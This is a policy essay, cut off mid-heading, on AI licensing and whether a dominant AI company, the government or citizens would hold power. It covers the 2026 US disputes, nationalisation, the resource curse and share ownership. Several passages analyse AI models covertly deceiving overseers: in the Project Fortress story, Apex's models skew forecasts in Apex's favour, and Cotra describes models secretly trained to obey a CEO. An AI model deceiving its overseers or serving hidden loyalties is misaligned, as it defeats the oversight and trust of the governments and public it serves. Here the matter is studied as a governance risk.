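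In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking American companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration has since completed the detailed framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but kept it confidential. Advocates asked for its release in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

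*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system. A voluntary review can work like a licence if companies are afraid to skip it, perhaps because they want government contracts. When the review is secret, a newcomer can't easily meet its standard, and outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers treat every company alike.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't license anyone either, so a newcomer that never signed could train whatever it liked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House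 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitments are voluntary, and Görgen notes that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company for breaking its word.

Stricter laws are possible. Wilkins describes Sanders and Casar's bill as gaining support among Democrats, who are about to take control of Congress, but it isn't clear that moderates will back it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

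The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates particular uses of AI. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants, and any company that meets them may sell its product. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, so the limits could become a form of licence. They could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward that idea a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist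 calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first word that actually came next, p₂ to the second and so on, then over N words

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. As training grew more efficient, a limit on compute would allow better models each year, but a limit on perplexity would not.

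A limit could make entry easier or harder. It would stop the leader first, and its followers could use the time to catch up. The best open-weight model is about three months behind, so even a short halt could erase much of the lead. But if proving that the safeguards worked cost billions, only the richest companies would ever get past the limit. It is too early to say which effect would be stronger because, as Constantin observes, the proposal doesn't set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty.

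The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to the idea that only a government and a few labs should have advanced AI. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, written in July 2026, he accepts that the risks are real and says he works on AI safety, but he points out that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but Barak thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it in either case. He would invest in safeguards and use evidence to judge how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work.

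A defender of restriction could answer that neither spies nor terrorists could have killed millions with a downloaded file. This is fair if models can help make weapons that deadly, but it supports strict tests for dangerous abilities more than it supports fixing the number of firms. Barak also doubts that a temporary monopoly would stay temporary, and compares it to revolutions that promise freedom and end in authoritarian rule. The East India Company's first charter was supposed to last fifteen years, but its monopoly lasted much longer.

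## Would the company or the government be in charge?

A government that decides which companies may sell AI can legally shut down the dominant one, though it may not dare to if the company's AI agents collect its taxes and protect its army's computers. Under Premise 3, the government has authority over the company, but it is unclear who actually makes the decisions.

In one version of the arrangement, the state commands the company. Officials decide what the company builds and whom it supplies, and executives who disobey lose their jobs or their freedom. China's regulators have shown they can overrule a very large company. In November 2020, they halted the stock market debut of the payments company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators in a speech. The debut would have been the largest in history.

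The company could instead control the government. Ministers would still sign the orders, but they would rely on the company's staff and AI to tell them what to sign. Or the leaders of both could rule together, with the president providing legal authority and an army and the chief executive providing AI. Legislators, judges and shareholders would lose the power to stop either of them.

### What each side holds over the other

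The government can tax the company, break it up, prosecute its executives or buy from other companies instead. Its soldiers could also occupy a data centre in an afternoon, but they couldn't run the models without engineers, or easily tell whether the models still served their former owners.

The company knows how its systems work and can change them while the government is using them. How much bargaining power this gives the company depends on the alternatives. Suppose the government gets services worth $100 billion a year from the company's AI, and the company makes $20 billion a year in profit from those contracts. If a competitor's AI is 90% as useful for the same price, ending the contracts costs the government $10 billion a year and the company $20 billion, so the company has more reason to give way. If the competitor's AI is only 20% as useful, the government loses $80 billion a year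 and the company can hold out.

The company's taxes would also give it power over the government. If it paid 60% of all government revenue and withheld a month's payment, the government would lose 5% of its annual income. That is not much of a threat, since the United States already borrows about a third as much as it collects. Long-term dependence on the company's taxes is more serious. Any rule that cut its taxable profits by 10% would cost the government 6% of its revenue every year, so officials would have a reason to avoid such rules even if the company never asked them to.

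Leaders who ruled together would have the same kinds of leverage over each other. The president could order the chief executive's arrest, but the chief executive might already have trained the president's AI to prevent it. Each would have to strike first or trust the other, unless they found a way to check what the AI would do.

### How Apex AI takes over Project Fortress

In the story of Project Fortress from 80,000 Hours, the government is in charge at first. In 2029, an American company called Apex AI builds AI that matches human scientists at AI research, and competitors, including some in China, do the same within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

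By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined company 60% of the compute behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. The models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, but nobody else has AI good enough to detect this. By 2035, the executives of Apex and Paradox could openly seize the council, but they already get every major decision they want.

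The failed attempt to block the merger is the first visible sign that control has passed to Apex, which never needed a majority of the seats to gain it. The decisive step probably came three years earlier, when the council began relying on the company it was supposed to oversee for advice and security. From then on, the president had no independent way to tell whether a forecast was honest.

A second supplier would not have helped much here. Citizens who ask an AI assistant about the merger are mostly using a model made by Apex or Paradox, and both companies want the merger to go through. The council needed an adviser with nothing to gain, such as a team of economists with their own data and a model that neither company had trained.

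80,000 Hours calls the story very stylised. The story depends on the strong assumption that Apex's AI keeps favouring Apex through years of use without an engineer leaking the secret or an outside test revealing it. That is easier to believe if one company's AI is far ahead of everyone else's.

### Depending on one company for defence

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) explains how a state could reach the same position without setting up a council. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use it to find and fix flaws that other people's AI could exploit. Auditors may need it to catch fraud at high speed, and police may need it to stop drones that can hunt a person down anywhere. Eventually every army would depend on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

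This is less dangerous while several companies sell similar models. But after an intelligence explosion, the leading company's AI could be so far ahead that no other system could defend against it. To protect itself from the company, the government would then have to buy the company's own AI.

Cotra describes two ways for the company to exploit this. It could train the AI it sold to the government to obey the company's chief executive, which would be like staffing the government with double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. Ensuring that several companies had similarly capable AI would prevent both, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange, and a closer race would leave less time for making AI safe.

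Cotra is more interested in two other remedies. One is to require companies to sell any model they use internally. Competitors could then use the leader's best model in their own research, and the government could use it to check the leader's other products. The rule would have to cover price and quantity, because a company could otherwise offer its model for a billion dollars an hour. Even at a fair price, a company that kept 90% of its compute for itself could run nine copies for every copy that outsiders ran. And if a model was dangerous in the wrong hands, the rule would still put it on sale to everyone.

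The other remedy is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. If it worked, this would have stopped Apex. It would do less against a government that commanded the company, because a government with a compliant legislature can change the law.

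A third party would have to verify compliance with either rule. If the inspectors could examine only the finished model, using weaker AI of their own, they would face the same difficulty as the Fortress council. They would do better to watch the training, where people can at least check who changed what and when.

In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch said that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch would have great control over what values AI companies trained into their models and which models they released. Linch thought this would bring its own dangers of concentrated power. Another commenter asked why people shouldn't try to stop AI from matching human researchers, which would avoid the choice between these dangers.

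### The disputes of 2026

The American government and American AI companies have already had several disputes about who decides. The first began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it can use to keep a company's products out of military contracts.

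The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

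The majority's reasoning is close to Cotra's. If a supplier can change how a model behaves after the army has come to depend on it, the army has a problem even if the supplier's intentions are good. But the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other companies sold comparable models. Anthropic could withstand the exclusion too, since investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion in November, while the ruling was in force. If there had been only one AI company, neither side could have done without the other so easily.

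AI companies have cooperated more with the government on code-breaking. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites anonymous sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. The NSA is also considering whether to require that researchers doing such work have security clearances and show it any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

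VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that every company paused, but describes much wider government involvement. According to the article, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If this is right, the government already has more control over AI companies than the voluntary review of new models suggests.

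Anthropic and OpenAI had given their own account in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) on 5 December, the day before VandeHei's article appeared. They said they had promptly told the government about the weaknesses and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They announced no pause and defended testing models for these abilities, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They also pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the two companies are restricting access to cryptographic research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions like these, though he called encryption a somewhat special case.

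Large technology companies and independent experts strongly oppose the proposed rules. They insist that controls on research would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The American government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption in the 1990s and failed. Supporters of PGP, an encryption program, published its source code as a book, which anyone could take abroad and scan.

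The NSA seems to have got what it wanted without a new law, but it depended on the companies to tell it what their unreleased models had found. It could judge the findings itself because it employs many of the world's best code-breakers. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency able to test the top models properly. If a company reported an equally alarming discovery in a field where the government had no such experts, officials might have to take the company's word for it.

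The companies have also failed to get things they asked the government for. In September 2026, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed this as "a SICK conspiracy", and *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also attacked Anthropic. A government controlled by the companies would probably not have treated them this way. Two weeks later, though, Trump signed the White House Accord, which in Görgen's view turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy. The companies did not get the binding law they had asked for, but they also avoided a regulator.

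### If the state owned the company

Nationalisation would appear to put the government in charge. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Ackerman's main evidence is a bill that Anthropic drafted. Ackerman says the bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage.

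Forethought weakly prefers that a government lead the first project to build AGI, for a different reason. Company boards exist to protect shareholders. They weren't designed to govern political power, and nobody has tested whether they can. By default, a private AGI would follow either the chief executive, which would probably lead to autocracy, or the company's governance, in which case the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it.

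The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so taking over the AI companies would be expensive. Anthropic alone, at its early December value of nearly $2.2 trillion, would cost about 40% of a year's federal revenue. A president who tried to take them over without Congress might also lose in court. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do it.

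A government's control over a company doesn't always match the share it owns. In 2025, the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel but got no seat on the board. The same year, it acquired a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. For an AI company, a government veto over how it trains and releases its models could matter more than government ownership of half its shares.

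Even if the state fully owned the company, it might not be in charge. Project Fortress put American AI development under a government council, and Apex still came to control it. A nationalised company would have the same engineers and models as before, and ministers would still need someone to tell them what the models were doing.

If the state did gain real control, much of the new power could go to one person. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. The title plays on the "unitary executive", a legal theory that gives the president control over the whole executive branch. The US federal government has about two million civilian employees. A president who spent one minute supervising each of them would need almost a full four-year term, without sleep.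 AI agents could check every employee's work against the president's wishes every day, or do the work themselves.

Staff can also refuse orders, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could replace the officials and soldiers they now depend on with AI loyal only to them. Nationalisation might therefore protect the country from a chief executive but give a president the same power. A law dividing control would help, for example one requiring both Congress and a court to approve any change to what the models obey.

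### How likely each version is

Few people have tried to estimate how likely these outcomes are. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that both happen would put the overall chance at about 7% (0.3 × 23%), plus the chance that so few people gain control without both conditions being met.

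Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which would be an extreme case of the state being in charge. In the other, a democratic head of government rules jointly with the head of a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader total about 8%, or roughly a third. nonplus considers these less likely because the company's own government would probably notice it growing that strong and could step in.

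That reasoning is strongest for a sudden grab for power. Apex succeeded because the government did not see it becoming too powerful, and by 2032 the president no longer had the means to stop it. The figures are also largely guesses by one author, nonplus, who gives wide ranges and says they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates too. The figures describe something narrower than the arrangement, which could exist with thousands of officials and executives sharing control.

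*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group, 272 experts from 37 countries, about 24 risks from AI between 2025 and 2030. The experts answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise their answers after seeing other people's. They rated only the risks they knew about, but could name others among their main concerns.

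One of the risks was "power centralization", which scored 3.47 out of 5 for expected severity. The highest score was 3.49, so its exact rank means little. On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

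These numbers can't be compared directly with nonplus's. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups and so making its benefits unequal, which could happen with ten competing companies and no dominant government. They counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also $100 billion of financial damage, which is less than 0.1% of a year's world output. The panelists were AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than practised forecasters.

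For most of the 24 risks in the survey, the experts gave the greatest responsibility for dealing with them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. For power centralisation, this means relying on the institutions whose leaders would have the most to gain from it. The survey did not cover whether a company or a government was more likely to end up with the power.

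## What hold would citizens keep?

Whether the company or the government ended up in control, its leaders would rule millions of people whose work they might no longer need. Until now, rulers have needed their populations to pay taxes, work, fight, staff offices and, in democracies, vote for them. Each of these needs gives people some hold over their rulers.

### What rulers need from people

A government funded by taxes gains when people earn more. Suppose a nursing course costs the state $50,000 and raises a student's lifetime earnings by $300,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets $90,000 back, so even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would pay for the course. If AI did the nursing and the course raised nobody's earnings, the state would get nothing back. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), applies this to schools, arguing that parents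 may still want human teachers but the state will have no economic reason to pay for them.

Workers can also go on strike. Rose Hadshar says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that labour is valuable and nobody can seize it, although a government can lock up the worker. Automation might strengthen strikers at first, because if AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job, the person who does the remaining hour can hold up the other nine. Once AI can do that hour too, the employer loses nothing when workers strike.

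Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and they have a reason to when a ruler mistreats the people they come from. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. The number of people a ruler needs depends partly on the weapons. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was cheap enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. An army of drones and robots could concentrate power again, as bronze did, since a few people might command all of it.

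Human officials have a less visible kind of power, because they decide how to apply the law and can delay or leak a plan they think is wrong. AI officials might take fewer bribes and answer letters faster, but they might also carry out any order immediately.

People don't need a job to vote, but automation could make elections matter less even if they continue. Hadshar imagines an America where political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer people the most money. Voters get richer and are fairly content, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment among themselves.

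Votes also depend on the other kinds of leverage, because someone has to make the loser of an election leave. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament were reluctant to use force, and legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. If the soldiers had been robots, much would have depended on who controlled their training. They might have kept the legislators out if they were loyal to the president, or protected them better than the human soldiers did if they were trained to obey the law.

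### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because their governments live on rent, which is income from owning something scarce. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, according to Drago and Laine. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation is that their rulers can pay for an army and a palace without educating their citizens.

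Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, which they call the intelligence curse. As AI replaces workers, governments would get more of their money from AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Spending on schools and hospitals would no longer bring in revenue, so governments would cut it, and people without incomes would struggle to stop them. Tax figures would give some warning. In 2022, company taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would worry if that figure rose towards the share that oil states get from oil.

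They give two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, while AI could do that work too. Oil also runs out, so the state's rulers have some reason to develop other industries before it does.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. But the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over two centuries and found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship.

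Countries with similar oil income can also turn out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 and most people remained extremely poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote for these figures, think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

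If that explanation is right, Oman's example is not very reassuring. Its people got good services because they could have rebelled, and Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to make rebellion much harder. A ruler who no longer feared a revolt could also take existing services away.

### Norway

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It put its oil money into a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or about $300,000 for each of its 5.6 million people. The government's guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. Norwegians can't withdraw their shares. Parliament decides how much to spend and on what, so people influence the fund by voting.

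The usual explanation is that Norway had good institutions before it had oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, more than sixty years before it found large reserves. According to Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised its finance ministry, it also had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government closely. Masi and Ricciuti's finding fits this explanation. But Norway also had an educated population and other industries, so it is hard to tell how much democracy helped.

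Today's rich democracies would enter an automated economy with courts, parties and newspapers already in place. This is probably the best reason for optimism.

However, Norway's institutions have never had to work without the other kinds of leverage. If oil provides 30% of the state's revenue, much of the other 70% comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. The state also still needs Norwegians to serve in its army and run its ministries. So although Norway's success is good evidence that a democracy can manage a large windfall, it is weak evidence that one can survive when the state needs almost nothing from its voters.

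A dominant AI company would also differ from an oil field as a source of government revenue, because it could employ lobbyists and advise the finance ministry. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse but that institutions alone would not be a stable solution.

### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to use one kind of leverage to protect the others, for example by voting for laws that save their jobs, because losing one kind can also weaken the rest.

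In their account, people keep institutions roughly aligned with their interests both deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because institutions need human work to run. Businesses make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend, and consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP. Culture has a similar limit, because ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear along with those communities. But AI could keep spreading such ideas even if no one believed them.

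In the imaginary country where one firm supplies 80% of AI labour, the process could happen without anyone trying to take power. It might start with bookkeepers losing their jobs, so local shops lose customers and the government loses income tax. The firm's taxes make up more of the budget, so ministers become more willing to do the firm favours. They drop a rule that a person must sign every company's accounts. The firm's agents also write much of the news about the change, which makes the change seem sensible. More accountants then lose their jobs, and the government depends on the firm even more.

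Redistribution could make citizens more dependent on the government. If the government taxed the firm and sent every bookkeeper a cheque, that would solve the problem of income, but people whose taxes once supported the government would rely on it for food and rent. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the bookkeepers' welfare would then depend on the state continuing to behave well.

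Losses that reinforce one another don't always run out of control. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each loss causes a further loss r times as large somewhere else. If r is less than 1, the total is

10 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, people lose 20 points in total before the process dies out. If r is 0.9, they lose 100. If r is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left. Kulveit and colleagues make a reasonable case that r is above zero, but their argument is qualitative and doesn't establish how large r is.

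*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption could easily be wrong. Ten million unemployed voters might elect a government that restricted AI while their votes still counted, or a financial crisis might cut off funding for new data centres. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies would use their growing wealth to oppose restrictions, and that governments would fear falling behind other countries. Both answers are plausible, but weaker if the losses come quickly and visibly enough for people to react.

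They also fear that AI systems could gain much of the influence and leave nobody in control, whereas under the arrangement a small group of people would remain in control.

### An elite that needs nobody

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) is more worried about that small group. The essay has no formal model. Carvalho deliberately explores a worst case, calls it a tail risk, and traces it to three "amplifiers" that could make AI's effects much larger.

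The first is economic concentration. Governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to compete with China, and the companies then buy up suppliers and customers until they own much of the economy. They can punish a business, or a whole country, by cutting off its AI. This depends on AI staying expensive to develop, and Carvalho thought that had become less likely after DeepSeek released another cheap and capable model in January 2025.

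The second amplifier matters most to citizens, and it works even if AI is cheap. Throughout history, the rich have needed other people. A feudal lord depended on his peasants for food, so he had to keep them alive. European elites later gave workers the vote and public services, partly because riots and strikes threatened their factories. An owner with enough robots would not need other people to grow his food, or have to worry about riots and strikes.

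Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the government taxes the cars the family sells, the wages it pays and the profits it spends in shops. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots, which would then grow its food, sew its clothes and clean its house. Nobody would buy or sell anything, so those taxes would raise no money, and the government couldn't fund a basic income even if it wanted to.

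This is probably too pessimistic about taxes. A government could tax the family's land or count its robots, as many governments already tax houses that aren't for sale. Few families could make their own advanced chips, so most would still have to trade with someone. But these replies depend on the government wanting to tax the family and being strong enough to do it.

The third amplifier is that people become less capable. Google DeepMind's first AlphaCode model did about as well as the median entrant in programming contests, and its successor beat 85% of entrants. Carvalho suggests that a student who hears this may decide not to learn programming. If many students do the same, the next generation will be easier to replace, and employers will have more reason to use AI. People would then gradually lose the leverage their work gives them, even before AI could do everything.

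Carvalho recommends judging mergers by how much control they concentrate, not only by their effect on prices. Countries other than the United States should build their own AI. Another proposal is sortition, or choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. Sortition would help against the danger Hadshar describes, because no party or company could pick those legislators in advance. But they would still need advice, and if it all came from one company's AI, they could end up in the same position as the council in the story of Project Fortress.

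### Very large fortunes

A few extremely rich people could also gain political influence while everyone else still had a vote. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists five kinds of danger from powerful AI. One is that AI could disrupt the economy by causing mass unemployment or "radically concentrating wealth". Another is that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" could use it to seize power.

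Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and would probably hold one of these fortunes himself. That makes his warning more credible, since few executives warn about the dangers of their own success. It is also a reason to look carefully at his remedies. He wants governments to pass limited rules for now and to do more only if evidence of danger becomes stronger, which would also be convenient for an AI company.

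Hadshar explains why a fortune might buy more political influence than it does today. AI makes it much easier to turn money into labour, because nobody has to find, train or persuade the workers. At the prices in the bakery example, $1 billion could pay about 83,000 bookkeepers or run about 1.7 million agents for a year. The agents could write to every voter individually, or search an opponent's entire past for something embarrassing. Other people could hire agents too, but someone with a thousand times as much money could hire a thousand times as many.

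### Taxing the firm

The simplest remedy that leaves production concentrated is to tax the firm and share out the money. This would support people's incomes well as long as the government remained willing. But the amount would depend on each year's budget, and people would have no claim on the firm itself. Even a well-established payment can shrink. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half.

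The firm might also move its profits abroad. Carvalho notes that France introduced very high taxes on top earners in 2013 and abandoned them the next year, after some had left and the taxes had raised little. Drago and Laine argue that a country which taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't. A firm with 80% of a country's AI labour would be in a strong position to threaten to leave, although leaving would be harder if it couldn't move its data centres.

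### A dividend or a vote

Citizens could own the firm instead. Suppose the imaginary country has ten million adults and the firm makes $200 billion in profit a year. Each adult gets one share, and the founders keep another 100,000, about 1% of the total. If the firm pays out all its profit, each adult receives about $19,800 a year.

How much control citizens have depends on the voting rules. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives an example in which shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. If citizens hold 10 million shares with one vote each and the founders hold 100,000 shares with a thousand votes each, the citizens have 10 million votes and the founders have 100 million.

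| How citizens benefit from the firm | Payment per adult | Citizens' share of the firm's votes |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% tax on its profit, shared equally | $10,000 | 0% |
| Shares without votes | $19,800 | 0% |
| One vote per share, but founders' shares have 1,000 | $19,800 | 9% |
| One vote for every share | $19,800 | 99% |

Citizens would notice no difference between the last three rows when the dividend arrived. But if the firm stopped supplying a newspaper that had criticised it, citizens with 99% of the votes could replace the directors, while citizens with 9% could only complain and would still receive their $19,800.

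Chains of companies can separate profit from control in a similar way. In an example from Carvalho, an investor buys 51% of a company, which buys 51% of ten others, each of which buys 51% of ten more. The investor controls all 111 companies, together worth $300 billion, but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits.

Even one vote per share has weaknesses. Ten million small shareholders would struggle to organise, and most would probably accept whatever the directors recommended. If people could sell their shares, the poorest might sell first. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who built up large holdings.

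Shared ownership would also give voters a reason to protect the monopoly. If the licensing office admitted a competitor that halved the firm's profit, each adult would lose about $9,900 a year in dividends. Lower prices would save them money, perhaps more than they lost, but the savings would be spread over thousands of purchases and much harder to notice. A politician who promised to keep the competitor out might win easily.

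Shareholders vote for the firm's directors but not for the government, which still runs the licensing office, the courts and the army. If citizens owned every share but had lost their political votes, the government could take the firm from them by decree.

### Open global investment

In Bostrom's proposal, one or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people, charities and governments worldwide could buy shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them.

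The single-company version of Bostrom's model is close to the arrangement this report considers. Bostrom suggests that friendly governments could help the company by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips and by letting it buy those competitors. He takes no position in the paper on whether one company would be better than several. He describes the model as "basically the status quo" and is not strongly committed to it, but wants to compare it with alternatives such as a national project.

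One attraction of share ownership is that it relies on property law, which courts and investors already understand. Powerful people who owned shares would have a selfish reason to defend everyone's property rights, and a rival government that could invest in the company might be less inclined to race against or threaten it.

Bostrom also argues that worldwide share ownership would be less unequal than an American national project. If a fraction p of the world's people own something equally and everyone else owns none of it, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. Both figures are extremely high. Among Americans, however, an equal stake for every citizen would be far more equal than the present ownership of shares.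 The poorest people in the world would get almost nothing under either plan unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

The promise not to impose special taxes is harder to reconcile with citizens keeping a hold. It protects small shareholders from a greedy government, but it also stops voters from taking a larger part of a monopoly's profits if their wages disappear. The government could still collect ordinary taxes, block a dangerous product or halt development, so the many Americans with no shares would have some influence through elections, though it might be the only influence they had.

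Drago and Laine would rather not leave production concentrated. They want people to have AI tools that make their own work more valuable and, later, AI that answers to its individual user. People in the country with the 80% firm could have either only if the licensing office allowed it.

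## Is it a surveillance state?

To keep people from getting unlicensed AI, the licensing office would have to find whoever was building or running it. How many people the office would have to watch depends on what it was trying to prevent.

A surveillance state routinely monitors everyone in order to control them, so detectives who follow one suspect don't create one. Neither does a census, which covers everyone but only once every few years and for other purposes. The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which ended in 2015, is a harder case. It was routine and covered many people, but officials said they used the records to find terrorists. Anyone who believes them would probably not call the United States at that time a surveillance state, although a government that wanted to control the population could have used the same records.

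### Other kinds of centralised order

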